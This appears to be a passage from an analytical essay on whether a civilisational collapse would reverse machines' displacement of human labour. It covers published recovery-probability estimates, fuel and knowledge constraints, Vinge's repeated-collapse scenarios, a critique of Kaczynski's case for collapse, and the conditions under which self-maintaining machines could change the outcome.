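| 10,000 years | 90 times | 20 percent | 59 percent | Over 99 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 10,000 years | 3 times | 1 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent | 95 percent |
| 90,000 years | 90 times | 2 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | Over 99 percent |
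| 90,000 years | 3 times | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent | 3 percent | 28 percent |

Even in the most favourable row, industry has an 80 percent chance of still being absent after 25 years, so a collapse this deep would probably reverse displacement for at least a generation. But in three of the four rows, industry is more likely than not to return within 10,000 years.

The formula uses the same chance of recovery for every year, but Baum and colleagues expect the chance to be highest early on, while people still remember how industry worked. It also applies to survivors who have lost both farming and industry. People who kept their farms, workshops and engineers could recover much sooner.

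Rodriguez estimates a 97 to 99.99 percent chance that people would eventually regain a technological civilisation. She bases this on the risk that a natural disaster would wipe them out before they recovered. That risk is about 1 in 870,000 a year, judging by how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. At that rate, the chance of avoiding extinction for 33,000 years, her longest estimate of the recovery time, is about 96 percent (e^(−33,000/870,000)), close to her lower figure.

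This calculation assumes that people will industrialise if they survive long enough. Farming societies might instead continue indefinitely without industrialising, and a low risk of extinction would not make that less likely. When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she now considered lasting stagnation somewhat more likely.

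MacAskill reportedly gives about a 95 percent chance of recovery if people still have coal that is easy to reach, and about 90 percent if they don't. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on his book, the researcher Haydn Belfield writes that his work also found that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely. These are informed judgements about something that has never happened. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the most extreme outcomes, describes deep uncertainty for the same reason.

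### Fuel, knowledge and climate

Survivors would find less fuel close to the surface than the first industrialists did. The scientist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that people have already extracted the easily reached oil, though plenty of shallow coal remains in places such as China and Russia. Rodriguez adds that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain mined in 1850. But coal in Wyoming would be little use to survivors in Europe unless they could ship it.

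Charcoal can replace coal in many furnaces, and people can make it wherever trees grow. *Irrecoverable collapse* questions whether it could support a new industrial revolution. The historian Tony Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal England and Wales burned in 1850 with firewood would have taken woodland about one and a half times their land area. Charcoal would have required even more, because making it wastes much of the wood's energy. A smaller population would have more forest per person, but its industry would also be smaller. Baum and colleagues think hydroelectric power is a promising alternative, and that survivors could mine the ruins of cities for steel and other metals.

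Hanson thinks used-up resources would matter little, because growth hasn't depended much on how many resources a country has. But that evidence comes from countries that could trade, and early survivors would have to use whatever was nearby.

Knowledge might survive better than fuel. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. Around 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. She acknowledges that people can't learn every skill from a book. Using a lathe well, for example, takes practice as well as a manual.

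Ruins alone may not be enough to recover a lost technology. Rodriguez notes that builders lost the Roman method of making concrete and didn't develop a modern equivalent until 1824, though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Engineers had made mortars that set under water several decades earlier, but the gap was still well over a thousand years. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* argues that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it.

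Rodriguez changed her mind about stagnation mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill is less worried. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), a critical review, quotes his view that warming would badly damage tropical farming but that temperate countries could adapt, so he finds it hard to see how warming could lead directly to collapse. His argument is about a working civilisation, however, and farmers after a collapse would find it harder to adapt without fertiliser factories, refrigerated ships or weather forecasts.

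The survivors might also refuse to rebuild. Baum and colleagues mention that survivors could blame industry for the catastrophe and reject it, as Butler's Erewhonians rejected machines. If every group did this and taught its children to do the same, people could keep their work even with fuel and books available. But competition between groups would make the rejection hard to sustain.

### Repeated collapses

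Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). In this scenario, software projects keep failing, customers stop paying for better computers, and hardware stagnates. Displacement would then halt without any catastrophe. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome if people avoided disaster.

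Vinge sketched three possible futures after that stagnation. In the first, countries return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War and a war destroys civilisation. He was sceptical of the early claims about nuclear winter, but worried that military planners work hard to make their arsenals more destructive. In the second, the population falls peacefully and everyone becomes prosperous. The third, which he called the Wheel of Time, is a series of disasters and recoveries over thousands of years. He thought this much more plausible than the peaceful version, but admitted that people know almost nothing about how deep or long such cycles would be.

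If Vinge's cycles happened, machines might displace people, disappear and displace them again. Each collapse could reverse the trend for centuries without ending it.

One collapse would also be evidence that another was more likely. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a civilisation at our level has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in a century, but thinks there is a 10 percent probability that the chance is 40 percent. Their overall estimate of the chance of collapse is about 5 percent (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4). If a collapse happens, the probability that the 40 percent figure is correct rises from 10 to 82 percent under Bayes' rule (0.04/0.049). Once civilisation has recovered, the chance of a second collapse is about 33 percent. MacAskill notes that more realistic starting beliefs would change less.

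### Kaczynski's argument for collapse

Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people, argued that the collapse of industrial society would be better than its continued growth. In his view, no society can steer its own development rationally. Organisations compete for power, and those that sacrifice short-term advantage for the future lose to those that don't. He expected this competition to take away people's freedom and eventually destroy most complex life on Earth. He thought a larger system would cause a larger disaster when it failed, so he concluded that an early collapse would do less harm than a late one.

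The first objection to a collapse is the number of people it would kill. Nearly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas. Modern medicine and clean water depend on industry too. A lasting worldwide collapse would probably kill billions of people, most of whom never agreed to die for someone else's idea of freedom. Kaczynski accepted that many would die, but argued that more would die if the collapse came later. His argument holds only if a later, worse collapse is nearly certain. Treaties and bans have limited some dangerous technologies, which makes such a collapse less certain, even if it doesn't show that people can control all of them.

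He also had trouble showing that the result would last. In his 1995 manifesto he argued that people would take a long time to rebuild industry and might not want to, since several advanced civilisations had gone centuries without industrialising. He conceded that industrial society might return after 500 or 1,000 years, but left that problem to later generations. If Rodriguez's and MacAskill's estimates are right, a return is likely, and the deaths of billions of people would have brought only a long delay.

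Kaczynski's own theory of competition makes this problem worse. If groups that seek short-term power always defeat groups that hold back, they should also do so among the survivors. A village that restarted a steel furnace could make better ploughs and weapons than its neighbours, who would have to copy it or submit. Kaczynski could reply that scarce fuel would stop anyone from rebuilding, but his argument would then depend on that scarcity. Baum and colleagues consider such a barrier possible but far from certain. If people could instead agree to restrain technology after a collapse, it is hard to see why they could never do so before one.

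### If machines could maintain themselves

A catastrophe might harm people more than machines if machines could keep themselves running. This is speculative, since no existing system can. Baum and colleagues raise the possibility only in a footnote, saying that a sufficiently automated economy might continue without human upkeep, but that technology in 2019 was not automated enough.

To maintain themselves without human help, machines would have to replace everything they depend on, including power stations, mines, chip factories and repair robots. Suppose a fraction d of all this equipment fails each year, and the machines can build new equipment equal to a fraction b of the total. The total grows only if b is larger than d. If 9 percent failed each year, the machines would have to replace at least 9 percent to prevent a decline. If a single essential part still needed a person to make it,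 b would fall to zero once the spare parts ran out, even if machines did 99 percent of the other work.

If machines ever met this condition, a pandemic could complete the displacement of humans, because it would kill workers but leave factories undamaged. Surviving owners could keep producing with very few people, and survivors without machines would have little bargaining power. A nuclear war would harm machines as well as people, because it would destroy factories and power lines, and soot would reduce the output of solar panels.

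If machines could not yet fully maintain themselves but needed only a few thousand specialists to keep them running, a country that protected those specialists could recover its automation long before its population recovered. The catastrophe would then briefly delay the displacement of humans instead of reversing it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from a permanent loss of human influence, which could happen even while people survived in comfort. The paper stresses that a severe disaster does not by itself establish either outcome, because each further step needs its own evidence. This case lacks evidence of a factory system that can run and replace itself without people.

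### Judging a possible collapse

After a cataclysm, the most useful early evidence is whether any large region can still make machine tools, electrical equipment and fertiliser. If one can, and it trades with its neighbours, machines will probably return within decades. Their return depends less on the number of deaths than on where the survivors live and what they can still produce.

AI and farm machinery need separate forecasts, because a country that can't replace its chips may lose AI within twenty years yet keep tractors and electric pumps for much longer. Office workers would then be needed again, if office work still existed, but few people would return to farm work.

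If no region keeps its industry, displacement will probably stay reversed for at least a generation. How much longer depends on whether survivors can get fuel and metal, and whether they train apprentices before the last experienced engineers die. Anyone who forecasts a permanent reversal would also have to explain what would stop every later generation, on every continent, from building machines again.
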